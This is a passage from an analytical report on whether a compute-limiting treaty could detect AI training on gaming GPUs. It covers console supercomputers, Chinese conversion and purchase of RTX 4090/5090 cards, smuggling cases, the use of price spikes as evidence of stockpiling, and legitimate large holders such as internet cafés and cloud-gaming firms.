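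Einstein@Home, a similar project that searches for gravitational waves, also had software for the PlayStation 3. Volkema and Khanna (2016) report in *Scientific Computing Using Consumer Video-Gaming Hardware Devices* that it had more than 430,000 participants and 7 million computers, with a total speed of 2.2 million billion operations per second. That is only about 0.3 billion per computer, whereas a single PlayStation 3 could peak at 153 billion in 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the 7 million computers were presumably switched off, busy with something else or no longer taking part. Any estimate of what gaming GPUs in private homes could contribute needs to be lowered in a similar way.

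### Sony withdraws the Linux option

Early PlayStation 3s had a feature called "Install Other OS", which let owners run Linux. Sony announced in *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) that an update on 1 April would disable it because of "security concerns". According to the games site Siliconera, Sony was probably responding to a way of hacking the console that George Hotz had discovered. A few weeks earlier, Sony had said it would keep the feature, as OSnews noted in *Sony Does 180*.

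Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose online play and could not run new games that required it, which mattered a lot to gamers but hardly at all to laboratories. The Air Force's consoles were not connected to Sony's network and kept working, according to Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support* (2010).

Replacing consoles was the main difficulty. Consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with the new software, and the slimmer model on sale since September 2009 had never supported Linux. The Air Force had to persuade Sony to sell it older consoles from a warehouse near Chicago. Brown (2010) reported in *Sony’s Linux lock-out on PS3 brings three lawsuits, riles Air Force* that other research groups faced the same repair problem and that Sony faced three lawsuits.

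Condor still opened eight months after the update. Khanna's cluster peaked at about 400 consoles, and part of it was still running in 2019. Sony had made clusters harder to expand or repair, but it could not shut down one that stayed offline.

### How far the comparison with gaming GPUs holds

The table compares the two console clusters with the larger of the two gaming-GPU clusters that trained Puro-2B.

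| | NCSA cluster (2003) | Condor Cluster (2010) | Puro-2B cluster (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 70 PlayStation 2s | 1,716 PlayStation 3s | 96 RTX 5090s |
| Price per device | under $200 | about $390 | $1,999 at launch |
| Memory per device | 32 MB | 256 MB | 32 GB |
| Network speed per device | Ethernet, speed not given | 1 gigabit per second | 50 gigabits per second |
| Main work | particle physics | radar images, text recognition | training a language model |

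Like gaming GPUs, the consoles sold by the million, cost much less than professional hardware with similar peak speed, and had little memory and slow links. Sony and NVIDIA also both used software to restrict what owners could do, and the Puro-2B group got around NVIDIA's restrictions on cards it already owned. Each company had more power over products it had yet to sell than over those already in a laboratory, which would weaken a treaty that relied on NVIDIA to disable cards already in use.

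The economics of consoles differ from those of gaming GPUs. Volkema and Khanna note that gaming hardware sometimes sells for less than it costs to make, because game sales make up the loss. A console in a cluster never runs a game, so Sony had little commercial reason to support such buyers. NVIDIA makes its money on the card itself, so its reason for keeping gaming cards out of data centers is presumably to protect sales of its more expensive chips.

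Consoles also fell behind data-center GPUs faster than gaming GPUs have. Sony kept the same basic processor for the PlayStation 3's whole life. By 2011, a server with two of NVIDIA's newer data-center GPUs did as much 64-bit arithmetic as 118 PlayStation 3s and was about 18 times as energy-efficient. Sony then dropped Cell for the PlayStation 4, which Khanna described as "just a regular old PC". NVIDIA has kept releasing faster gaming GPUs, although its data-center chips have improved more quickly.

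Like gaming GPUs, the PlayStation 3's Cell processor shared its design with professional hardware. IBM used 12,960 chips from the Cell family in Roadrunner, a $100 million machine built in 2008 for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to *The PlayStation Supercomputer* (2018). Roadrunner was the first computer to sustain a million billion operations per second on the standard test.

The bigger difference is in software. Cell needed specially written programs, which lost most of their value when the chip disappeared. Gaming GPUs can run much of the software written for data-center chips, so improvements in mainstream training software can reach them without a rewrite. Sun and colleagues, for instance, used Megatron-LM on their RTX 4090s.

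Khanna moved from consoles to other gaming hardware. In 2016 he and Volkema compared a $649 AMD gaming card with a $5,499 NVIDIA data-center GPU. The gaming card was slightly faster on all four of the 32-bit tests they highlighted. But two of the three calculations they used to study data transfer slowed markedly when the two researchers counted the time to move data over PCIe.

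## Gaming GPUs in Chinese AI work: what is documented

Chinese developers have an unusually strong reason to do AI work on gaming GPUs, because US export rules restrict the data-center chips they would otherwise buy. Reports of gaming GPUs in Chinese data centers are common, but most don't include what the cards were used for. That matters for a treaty on training, because the cards can also be used to fine-tune finished models or to run them to answer users' questions (inference).

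Running a model on a gaming card is much easier than training one. Running takes one or two bytes of memory per weight, while training takes 12. An RTX 4090 with 24 GB can hold up to 12 billion weights at 16 bits or 24 billion at 8 bits, but it can train only about 2 billion. Cards that run a model have no gradients to exchange, so each can serve different users without a fast network. Fine-tuning also needs far less arithmetic than training from scratch. By itself, a report that a Chinese data center has gaming cards is therefore better evidence of running or fine-tuning models than of training a large one.

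### Papers that name their hardware

The strongest evidence comes from researchers who describe their own cards and publish measurements. Luo and colleagues trained a finished model, Puro-2B, from scratch on up to 96 RTX 5090s, while Sun and colleagues only timed short training runs of Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s.

Zhenbo Sun, lead author on the MEPipe paper, also contributed to the early stages of Puro-2B, so the two projects are not independent. They show what one circle of specialists at a leading university can do, but they are weaker evidence that the practice is widespread in China.

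Both projects have links to companies. Guanyu Feng, one of MEPipe's six authors, worked at Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models. That suggests some commercial interest in cheaper training hardware, but it doesn't show that Zhipu trained its own models this way. Yanfu Investments supplied computing power for Puro-2B. That training run shows that a Chinese group could assemble dozens of full-speed RTX 5090s, not only the slower version that NVIDIA made for China.

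High-Flyer, the investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, is a less convincing case. The large cluster it has described in detail, Fire-Flyer 2, uses A100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its 2024 technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between GPUs. Even if the fund used gaming cards in its early years, that would be poor evidence of how DeepSeek trains its language models.

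### Tenders and university purchases

Public tenders show what Chinese buyers plan to install. The largest plan involving gaming cards, according to a news article in the LexisNexis database, is for a computing hub in the western region of Xinjiang. An organization called Urumqi Jiangsuan issued the tender on 6 June, apparently in 2025. The hub would combine 12,000 RTX 4090s with more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, for a planned speed of 20,000 petaflops (20 billion billion operations per second).

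The RTX 4090s would supply about a tenth of that speed if they keep their sums in 32 bits, or a fifth with 16-bit sums. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured on 64 cards, 12,000 such cards could perform about 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ used to train Apertus-70B. Each card would probably run more slowly in a cluster that large.

The tender shows what the buyer wanted, but it may never have led to a delivery. It called for thousands of H200s when US rules required a license to export them to China. If the hub opened as planned, its H200s would have about four times the combined peak speed of its RTX 4090s, much more memory, and faster links, so the operator would have good reason to train large models on the H200s and keep the gaming cards for smaller jobs.

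Other public projects in the same article involved data-center chips. A firm owned by the government of Binhai county, in eastern China, asked for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s. Plans for a project in Burqin county, in northern Xinjiang, included 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with H100s or H200s.

University purchases are smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

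The chips cost about $30,000 on average, several times the price of an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, so most of the money probably went on data-center chips. The purchases are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese laboratories but weak evidence about gaming GPUs. C4ADS warns that its count almost certainly understates the trade because it includes only chips that the records mention explicitly.

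### The smuggling indictment of 2026

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the allegedly smuggled goods as high-end servers with GPUs commonly used for AI. Connor reported on the hardware site TweakTown that the case involves both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

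Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that prosecutors allege Lui and others sent restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false papers about the buyers. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

Gaming cards were probably a small part of this trade. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the period Kovar describes, so the indictment may mention it only as an example of a controlled chip. The prices also suggest data-center hardware. In one alleged order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, while a server with eight RTX 4090s cost about $30,000 in October 2024.

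Some of the other servers may have held RTX 4090s. The charges are still allegations, and they concern the export of the servers, so they are poor evidence of whether the buyers trained models on them.

### Workshops that rebuild gaming cards

Press reports give the best picture of how gaming cards enter Chinese data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, which draws on the Financial Times, covers the weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023. A factory manager said his plant took apart more than 4,000 gaming cards in December, up from about 1,000 in November. The RTX 4090 was the most popular model, and several other factories were doing the same.

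A cluster of 4,000 RTX 4090s, running at the speed Sun and colleagues measured, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, slightly more than the Chinese company MiniMax used to train MiniMax-Text-01. But the factory's customers were mainly public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stocked up on data-center chips before the rules changed, and each presumably bought a small share of the output.

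The factory was also testing the RTX 4090 D, the slower version for China. The Financial Times suggested that this card might not be powerful enough to train large language models. That doubt seems overstated, because the card does arithmetic only 11% slower than the RTX 4090 and has the same amount of memory. Still, the comment suggests that some people in the trade were considering training.

Conversion later spread to the RTX 5090. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video from the Chinese site Bilibili in which robotic arms remove the processors and memory chips from retail cards and machines solder them onto new circuit boards. An automatic inspection system then checks the results.

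The video shows shelves full of cards but doesn't allow an exact count. TechRadar expects the finished cards to go into AI research and training. That use is inferred from the cards' design, because the video documents only their production.

### What conversion changes

A converted card fits into two slots and is cooled by a blower, a single fan that pushes air along the card and out of one end, which suits a server with many cards side by side. The workshop also moves the power connector, often awkwardly placed for a server, to the end of the board. These changes do not make the processor faster.

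Some workshops also install more memory on the cards. The table shows the effect on an RTX 4090. The model sizes exclude activations and other working space, so the practical limits are lower.

| | Retail card | Converted, 24 GB | Converted, 48 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | usually three slots or more | two slots | two slots |
| Peak speed, 16-bit with 32-bit sums | 165 TFLOP/s | 165 TFLOP/s | 165 TFLOP/s |
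| Link, each direction | 32 GB/s | 32 GB/s | 32 GB/s |
| Largest model it can train alone | 2 billion weights | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| Largest model it can run alone, 16-bit | 12 billion weights | 12 billion | 24 billion |

The extra memory would help a training cluster considerably because a model could be split into fewer pipeline stages. Sun and colleagues had to use 16 stages to fit their 34-billion-weight model on 24 GB cards. With 48 GB cards, eight stages would leave about 24.6 GB free on each card.

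Conversion does not speed up the slow links between cards, so even a cluster of 48 GB cards would be a poor choice for models with very wide layers.

### The cards that data centers resold in 2025

Converted cards reached data centers in large numbers. In spring 2025, some Chinese operators were selling off large stocks of 48 GB RTX 4090 Ds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, which cites the trade publication DigiTimes. The cards sold for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,700 to $5,500).

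The operators had bought the cards to rent out computing power. DigiTimes estimated that a data center needed to keep more than 70 to 75% of its capacity in use to make a profit, but use was below 20%. It would have taken three to five years of rental income to recover the cost of a card, and some owners had bank loans to repay.

The resale shows that commercial operators owned 48 GB gaming cards and had too little work for them. It doesn't show what the cards were used for, since customers could rent them to train, fine-tune or run a model. It is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers were then so short of computing power that they trained large models on whatever hardware they could find. But the idle cards may have sat in small data centers without fast networks, where nobody could have trained a large model.

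The surplus did not last. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* cited a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million NVIDIA gaming and workstation GPUs to cover a shortage of AI computing power. Chinese production of AI chips had doubled that year but still fell short of demand from the largest companies.

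This is the largest published figure for such purchases, but it combines gaming and workstation GPUs. A workstation GPU can have three times the memory of an RTX 5090. If all one million cards were RTX 5090s, they would equal about 210,000 H100s in peak speed for 32-bit calculations. Because some are workstation cards, the total for gaming cards must be lower, by an unknown amount.

### What the largest Chinese companies use

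The companies that train China's largest models have better options than gaming GPUs. MiniMax, like DeepSeek, trained a leading model on H800s. According to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, ByteDance bought more NVIDIA chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. According to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of H20s, a data-center chip that NVIDIA made for China, and later sold some to Tencent and Alibaba.

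Chinese chips are another source. Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026) reports that Chinese makers took nearly 41% of China's AI server market in 2025. T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, shipped about 265,000 cards that year, according to Reuters' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks*. Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each shipped about 116,000.

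Fortune (2026) reports a Chinese government plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technology such as chips. That requirement would sharply limit the use of gaming GPUs in public data centers built under the plan.

Chinese companies can also rent data-center chips in other countries. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that companies rushed to secure this capacity in November because they feared Washington would restrict remote access. Renting gives customers fast links and large memory without importing chips, and for a large training run it is much simpler than building a cluster of gaming cards. Buying is also possible, since the United States now reviews applications to export H200s to China case by case.

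Smugglers have also concentrated on data-center chips. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice (2025) announced a case in which the defendants allegedly exported 400 A100s before the authorities stopped further shipments of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting servers worth billions of dollars (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The Washington Times (2026) lists the chips in that case as B200s, H100s and H200s.

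A 2025 case against a Californian company, ALX Solutions, follows the same pattern. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025) alleges at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, with payments from Hong Kong and China. The complaint quotes a description of the chip as "designed specifically for AI applications", which does not fit a gaming GPU. Smugglers have good reason to prefer data-center chips, since one H100 matches the peak training speed of six RTX 4090s in much less space.

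Prosecutors may pursue the most valuable shipments first, so court cases probably understate the trade in gaming cards. A reseller who carries a few RTX 4090s abroad is unlikely to appear in a federal indictment.

### Training, fine-tuning or running models

The best evidence of how large companies plan to use GPUs outside the data-center category concerns workstation cards. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cites three people familiar with the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, who said the companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference. Commercial deliveries will begin in 2027, so the cards are not yet in use.

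Chinese customers have asked for more than 6 million of NVIDIA's 84 GB cards, but NVIDIA can make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). If these customers want the cards mainly for running models, they are unlikely to choose cards with 24 or 32 GB for training models.

Puro-2B is firm evidence that Chinese researchers have trained a small language model from scratch on gaming GPUs, and MEPipe shows that these cards can at least run larger models through the training cycle at a useful speed. Commercial use for inference is likely, because operators rented out converted cards, the cards' memory suits the work, and large companies have said they want similar hardware for it.

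Fine-tuning is also likely, especially at the small labs that bought converted RTX 4090s, though the evidence is more what the cards can do than documented examples. Training small models at these labs is plausible for the same reason, and the companies would have little incentive to publish it.

The evidence does not support the claim that a leading Chinese company has trained one of its large models on gaming GPUs. The companies that name their hardware used data-center chips, and the others had access to chips better suited to the work. A secret run remains possible, and the Urumqi tender is the strongest reason to take that seriously because it describes 12,000 gaming cards in one place. Proof that those cards arrived and details of the network connecting them would be much better evidence of large-scale training than another count of converted cards.

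## Whether price spikes and shortages reveal bulk buying

Anyone buying thousands of gaming GPUs is buying from a market that gamers and journalists watch closely. Heavy buying raises prices, so a sudden jump could be evidence that someone is stockpiling. If that inference were reliable, treaty inspectors could use shop prices alone as a warning.

Price jumps are a useful sign of bulk buying only if they happen when somebody is stockpiling cards and rarely happen otherwise. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. If a jump is twice as likely when somebody is stockpiling as when nobody is, seeing one doubles the odds that a stockpiler exists. Past price spikes give a rough idea of that ratio.

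### Two cryptocurrency booms

Cryptocurrency miners are the best test case because they did buy gaming cards in bulk. They used the cards to earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, by solving puzzles. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. The GTX 1070, a gaming card that should have cost about $380, sold for more than $700, according to TechYes' *Bitcoin graphics cards pc prices surge*. Dow (2017), in *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards*, estimated that mining had accounted for 4.6 million card sales since early 2015.

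Even NVIDIA could not identify which cards cryptocurrency miners had bought, judging by *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order by the US stock-market regulator (the SEC). NVIDIA's gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year earlier in two successive quarters of 2017. Sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were driving up demand, and employees estimated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. NVIDIA did not tell investors about mining's role, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

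The second boom began in 2020. The RTX 3080, listed at $699, sold for as much as $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*. The pandemic had also raised demand for games and disrupted chip supplies, so the price alone could not show how much miners had bought.

Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, estimated the miners' share from sales quantities. Gamers often buy a card along with a new PC, while large mining farms buy only cards, so Peddie compared card sales with PC sales and attributed the excess over the usual ratio to miners and speculators. He estimated that they bought about 700,000 high-end and midrange cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of those shipped. He warned that the general parts shortage and resellers' use of automated programs to buy up stock had made the method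 less precise.

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, tested whether miners influenced GPU prices. Miners will pay more for a card when ether rises because the card earns more, while a gamer's valuation does not depend on ether. Only the cards with the most mining speed per dollar should therefore follow the ether price. In the summer of 2021, new cards resold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices. When ether rose by 1% in a day, the price of the RTX 3080 rose by 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%. These two cards offered the most mining speed per dollar, and the other two cards Wilson tested showed no significant link. Even for the RTX 3080, ether explained less than 8% of the daily variation in price.

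Observers could recognize the mining boom while it was happening because the ether price was public. The nearest equivalent for AI is the hourly rental price of a GPU. If RTX 5090 prices rose and fell with rents for data-center chips, that would suggest that AI users were setting the card's price. It would not show whether a few large buyers or many small ones held the cards.

The miners' purchases became easier to see after they ended, when cryptocurrency prices fell and miners sold their used cards. One index of graphics card prices dropped 40% between December 2021 and April 2022, and prices fell by another 15% on average in May, according to Fortune (2022).

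### The RTX 4090 and the export rule of October 2023

The United States announced its new chip rule on 17 October 2023. *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar* (Zheng and Fan, 2023) reported that two days later, the price of an RTX 4090 at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market rose 20% in one day, to 20,000 yuan ($2,735). Some online shops asked 40,000 to 50,000 yuan, nearly triple the list price, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. DIGITIMES blamed rumors of a complete ban, along with hoarding and speculation, and expected prices to return to normal.

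Prices came down only part of the way. 3DTested's *AMD's RX 7900 XTX faces price hikes in China* put the usual Chinese price at about $2,772, 54% above the suggested price. In the United States, the cheapest RTX 4090 rose from $1,599 to $1,999. PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms* linked this to traders buying for China, but could not confirm pictures that supposedly showed their stock.

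AI buyers were accumulating RTX 4090s that winter, as the conversion workshops show. But the price peaked within days of the announcement, while the best-documented workshop was busiest in December. Panic among shops and gamers explains the peak. The premium that remained could have come from AI demand, reduced supply or both, and nobody could tell from the price how much each contributed.

### The RTX 5090 launch in 2025

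When the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, its average price on eBay was about $6,000, three times the list price. It fell to about $4,000 over the following weeks, according to Digital Trends' *RTX 5090 prices drop from outrageous to just ridiculous*, which used figures compiled by a Reddit user.

Prices rose mainly because cards were in short supply. Corsetti (2025) reported in *Nvidia RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 prices soaring* that card makers such as MSI had received only a fraction of the units they expected. Hintze reported in *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke* that German buyers could find the RTX 5090 for close to its list price until August 2025.

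The launch price of the RTX 5090 would have been a poor guide to how badly Chinese AI companies needed gaming cards, because Chinese data centers were selling off surplus ones that spring. If inspectors learned to ignore price spikes at launch, a stockpiler could buy during a launch without attracting attention.

### The memory shortage of 2026

TechSpot (2026) tracks the cheapest new card in stock in ten countries. The table shows its US prices for the RTX 5090 and the midrange RTX 5070. The later figures come from a TechSpot (2026) update.

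| Date | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | RTX 5070 (12 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2,500 | $480 |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | $550 |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | $600 |
| August 2026 | $4,900 | $800 |

Memory chips became much more expensive over this period, which explains part of the increase in GPU prices. If memory caused the whole $320 rise in the RTX 5070's price, it added about $27 per gigabyte. At that rate, it would have added about $850 to the price of an RTX 5090, which rose by $2,400. The true amount is probably smaller. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) put the price of a graphics memory module at $20, so the 16 modules in an RTX 5090 would total $320.

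The remaining $1,550 or more could have arisen without a stockpiler. NVIDIA cut production of another card, the RTX 5070 Ti, and its price rose 25% in three months. RTX 5090s were scarce too. TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026) attributes part of the Chinese increase in July to shops building up stock. People who want to run AI models on their own computers also compete for the RTX 5090 because of its memory.

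There was also evidence that AI companies were buying gaming GPUs. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) cited a June Financial Times report in which several traders said Chinese customers were increasingly buying gaming processors that could be modified for AI. In September, RTX 5090s sold directly by American online retailers almost disappeared within a week, and other sellers asked about $6,400 to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Two days later, Hintze repeated a claim that Chinese AI companies were hoarding the cards but gave no evidence.

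The October report that Chinese companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs in a year makes the claim more believable. Anyone who inferred bulk buying from the September price was probably right. But the price of the RTX 5090 would have risen that year anyway, and the evidence that AI companies were the buyers came from the traders' accounts and the purchase figures.

### How large a purchase would show

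A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would need 6,000 to 19,000 RTX 5090s, as estimated earlier, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 60,000 to 190,000. If the RTX 5090 sells as the RTX 4090 did in its first year, NVIDIA's partners sell roughly 180,000 to 300,000 a quarter.

Suppose that supply is fixed and that other buyers cut their purchases by 2% (an illustrative assumption) for every 1% rise in price. If the stockpiler takes a share q of the supply, the price is multiplied by 1/√(1 − q).

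| Cards bought | Share of one quarter's sales | Price rise if bought in a quarter | Price rise if bought over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2–3% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| 19,000 | 6–10% | 3–6% | about 1% |
| 60,000 | 20–33% | 12–22% | 3–4% |
| 190,000 | 64–100% | 66% or more | 9–16% |

In August 2026 the RTX 5090 cost 23% more in the United States than a month earlier. When prices change that much, only a purchase of 190,000 cards in one quarter would clearly stand out.

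The mining boom suggests that prices could react more strongly. Under the same assumption, miners taking a quarter of the supply would have raised prices by only 15%, but prices roughly doubled. Other causes presumably contributed. If miners had caused the whole increase, buyers would have been so insensitive to price that a purchase of 19,000 cards in one quarter would raise the price by 17 to 30%. In a calm market, then, purchases might start to show at between 20,000 and 60,000 cards a quarter.

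A patient buyer could stay below that level. Buying 60,000 cards over two years would account for 3 to 4% of sales, and the buyer could reduce the effect further by mixing models and buying in several countries. Peddie's comparison of card and PC sales would not reveal this either, because 60,000 cards are half a percent of the 12 million desktop cards sold in a quarter.

### Price gaps between countries and models

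If buyers in one country want cards they cannot legally import, the price there should rise above the price elsewhere by enough to pay smugglers. In late October 2026, merchants in Huaqiangbei quoted more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) for an RTX 5090, according to Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise* (2026). That was about a quarter more than the cheapest RTX 5090s cost in the United States in November. Part of the difference may be sales tax, which American shops leave out of their prices.

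A price gap of that size is weak evidence of smuggling. Japan faces no such restriction, yet NVIDIA cards there cost up to 41% more than on Amazon's American site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan*.

Comparing two models in the same market is more revealing. The Huaqiangbei merchants asked about 30,000 yuan ($4,500) for the RTX 5090 D, which is slower than the RTX 5090 only at AI arithmetic. Gamers have little reason to pay $3,000 more for the RTX 5090. The merchants may have meant the RTX 5090 D V2, but that card is also nearly as fast in games. The gap suggests that AI users set the price of the RTX 5090, although the merchants said that gamers were the main users and blamed the price rise on component supplies.

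AI demand is easier to see in the prices of hardware that gamers don't buy. Mujtaba reports that a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 data-center chips cost more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) on China's black market in June, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. The much larger premium fits the evidence that Chinese AI companies prefer data-center chips when they can get them.

### Leftover parts, customs records and used cards

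Converting a gaming card leaves an unused cooler and usually an empty circuit board. A workshop that converts 4,000 cards a month is left with 4,000 coolers, far more than ordinary repairs would produce. A large number of RTX 5090 coolers on second-hand sites would therefore be good evidence of conversion. But the workshop could scrap them, and a buyer who leaves the original coolers on the cards would have none to sell.

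Converted cards also appear for sale. In September 2026, a seller on Alibaba's marketplace offered an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory for less than $4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. An ordinary RTX 5090 costs more than that, and Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, questioned the price and the specifications. A listing like this does not prove that the card exists or that anyone has made thousands of them.

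Orders for graphics memory would reveal little about bulk buying. Doubling the memory of 10,000 RTX 4090s takes 240,000 GB. The 12 million desktop cards sold in a quarter use 400 times as much, or 96 million GB, if they average 8 GB each. Customs records could help if they listed individual models, but customs codes generally group graphics cards with other computer parts, and smugglers can declare the cards as something else.

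Used cards coming up for sale are strong evidence that somebody bought in bulk, as when miners sold theirs in 2022 and Chinese data centers sold theirs in 2025. But this evidence may come too late, because a 100-day training run could be over long before its owner sells the cards.

### What prices add to other evidence

A price spike alone is weak evidence that someone is stockpiling GPUs. Prices spiked in at least four of the six years from 2017 to 2022, before the documented rush of AI buyers for the RTX 4090. If spikes are that common when nobody is stockpiling, a new one can raise the odds of stockpiling by a factor of at most 1.5, even if stockpiling always causes a spike. An inspector who thought the chance was 5% should raise it to about 7% at most. Six years is a small sample, so these figures are rough.

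Inspectors could learn more from prices by first accounting for known causes. Demand from gamers or speculators would be much less likely to explain a price rise that exceeds what memory costs account for, affects the RTX 5090 more than the 5090 D, follows GPU rental prices and lasts for months. Inspectors would still need sales records or inspections to tell whether the cards had gone to one cluster or to thousands of small users.

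Prices can also help check a specific report. The Urumqi tender for 12,000 RTX 4090s apparently dates from after the RTX 5090 went on sale. A supplier would probably have had to gather remaining stock and used cards, so a jump in Chinese RTX 4090 prices in the following months would be evidence that the cards were delivered. Steady prices would be weaker evidence that they were not, because a supplier might already have had the cards in stock.

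## Businesses that lawfully hold many gaming GPUs

Price data do not show who owns the cards, and many large owners have ordinary reasons to hold them. Internet cafés, cloud-gaming companies, render farms, cryptocurrency miners, rental firms, universities and distributors all keep gaming GPUs in large numbers. An inspector who finds a thousand RTX 5090s in one building has to judge whether the owner's business explains them. At the per-card speed of the 96-card Puro-2B cluster, a thousand cards could do all the arithmetic of the Puro-2B run in one day and perform 10²⁴ operations in two months.

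### Internet cafés and esports hotels

China's internet cafés hold a very large stock of gaming GPUs. At the end of 2025, the country had 93,100 cafés and 29,500 esports hotels, which put gaming PCs in guest rooms, according to 虎嗅's *网吧的第二春* (2026), a Chinese business news article that uses an industry association's figures. Together they had 11.36 million computers, of which 1.43 million were in the hotels. That is an average of about 107 per café and 48 per hotel, so a café with 1,000 cards would have about nine times the average if each computer has one card.

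Most graphics cards in internet cafés are poorly suited to training. *AI时代，网吧“死灰复燃”？* (黎, 2026) cites Steam data that put the usual range between the RTX 4060, with 8 GB of memory, and the RTX 5070, with 12 GB. That is too little for one card to train a model with more than about a billion weights. Some expensive private rooms have RTX 5090s, which cost the cafés nearly 40,000 yuan (about $6,000) each. If one computer in a hundred had an RTX 5090, cafés and hotels would hold about 114,000 of them, but fewer than one per business. These businesses could therefore explain a large national stock, but not a large stock in one place.

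Cafés also tend to mix generations of cards. 虎嗅 describes owners moving old cards from private rooms to the main hall when they upgrade. Training clusters work best with identical cards because the others have to wait for the slowest one. Uniform cards are only weak evidence of training, since some new cafés install RTX 5080s throughout.

Computer use at an internet café rises and falls with the number of customers. Chinese cafés and esports hotels had 5.57 billion visits in 2025, according to 虎嗅's *网吧“悄然”复兴* (2026), or about 1.3 per computer per day. Visits would have to last 16 hours on average to keep the computers busy 90% of the time.

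However, night use is normal. In 虎嗅's *方圆3公里能开出20家* (2026), an owner with about 100 computers reports at least 45 overnight customers a night. Sixth Tone's *Check in, Log on, Stay for Months* (2026) describes a small-town café where some people stay for months. An inspector should therefore look for cards that never have a quiet period and compare the power records with paid sessions.

### Cloud gaming

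A cloud-gaming company runs games on its servers and streams the picture to cheap terminals, which some cafés now use instead of PCs. In March 2026 a café in Nantong, in eastern China, moved all its computing to a China Mobile data center tens of kilometers away, according to 黎. In the city of Taizhou, 181 cafés, or 63% of the total, had moved to the cloud by November 2025. This moves the GPUs from cafés to server rooms, which look much more like a training cluster.

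Shunwang, a Chinese company that began by selling café software, has more than 330 server sites in nearly 200 cities. Together they can run 50,000 game streams at once, or about 150 per site, and serve nearly 800,000 terminals. One card can run one demanding game or several lighter ones, so an average site probably needs no more than 150 cards. 中财网's *顺网科技云算力加速扩张 端游回暖驱动广告与云收入双升* (2026) reports that Shunwang added another 5,000 streams in the second quarter of 2026.

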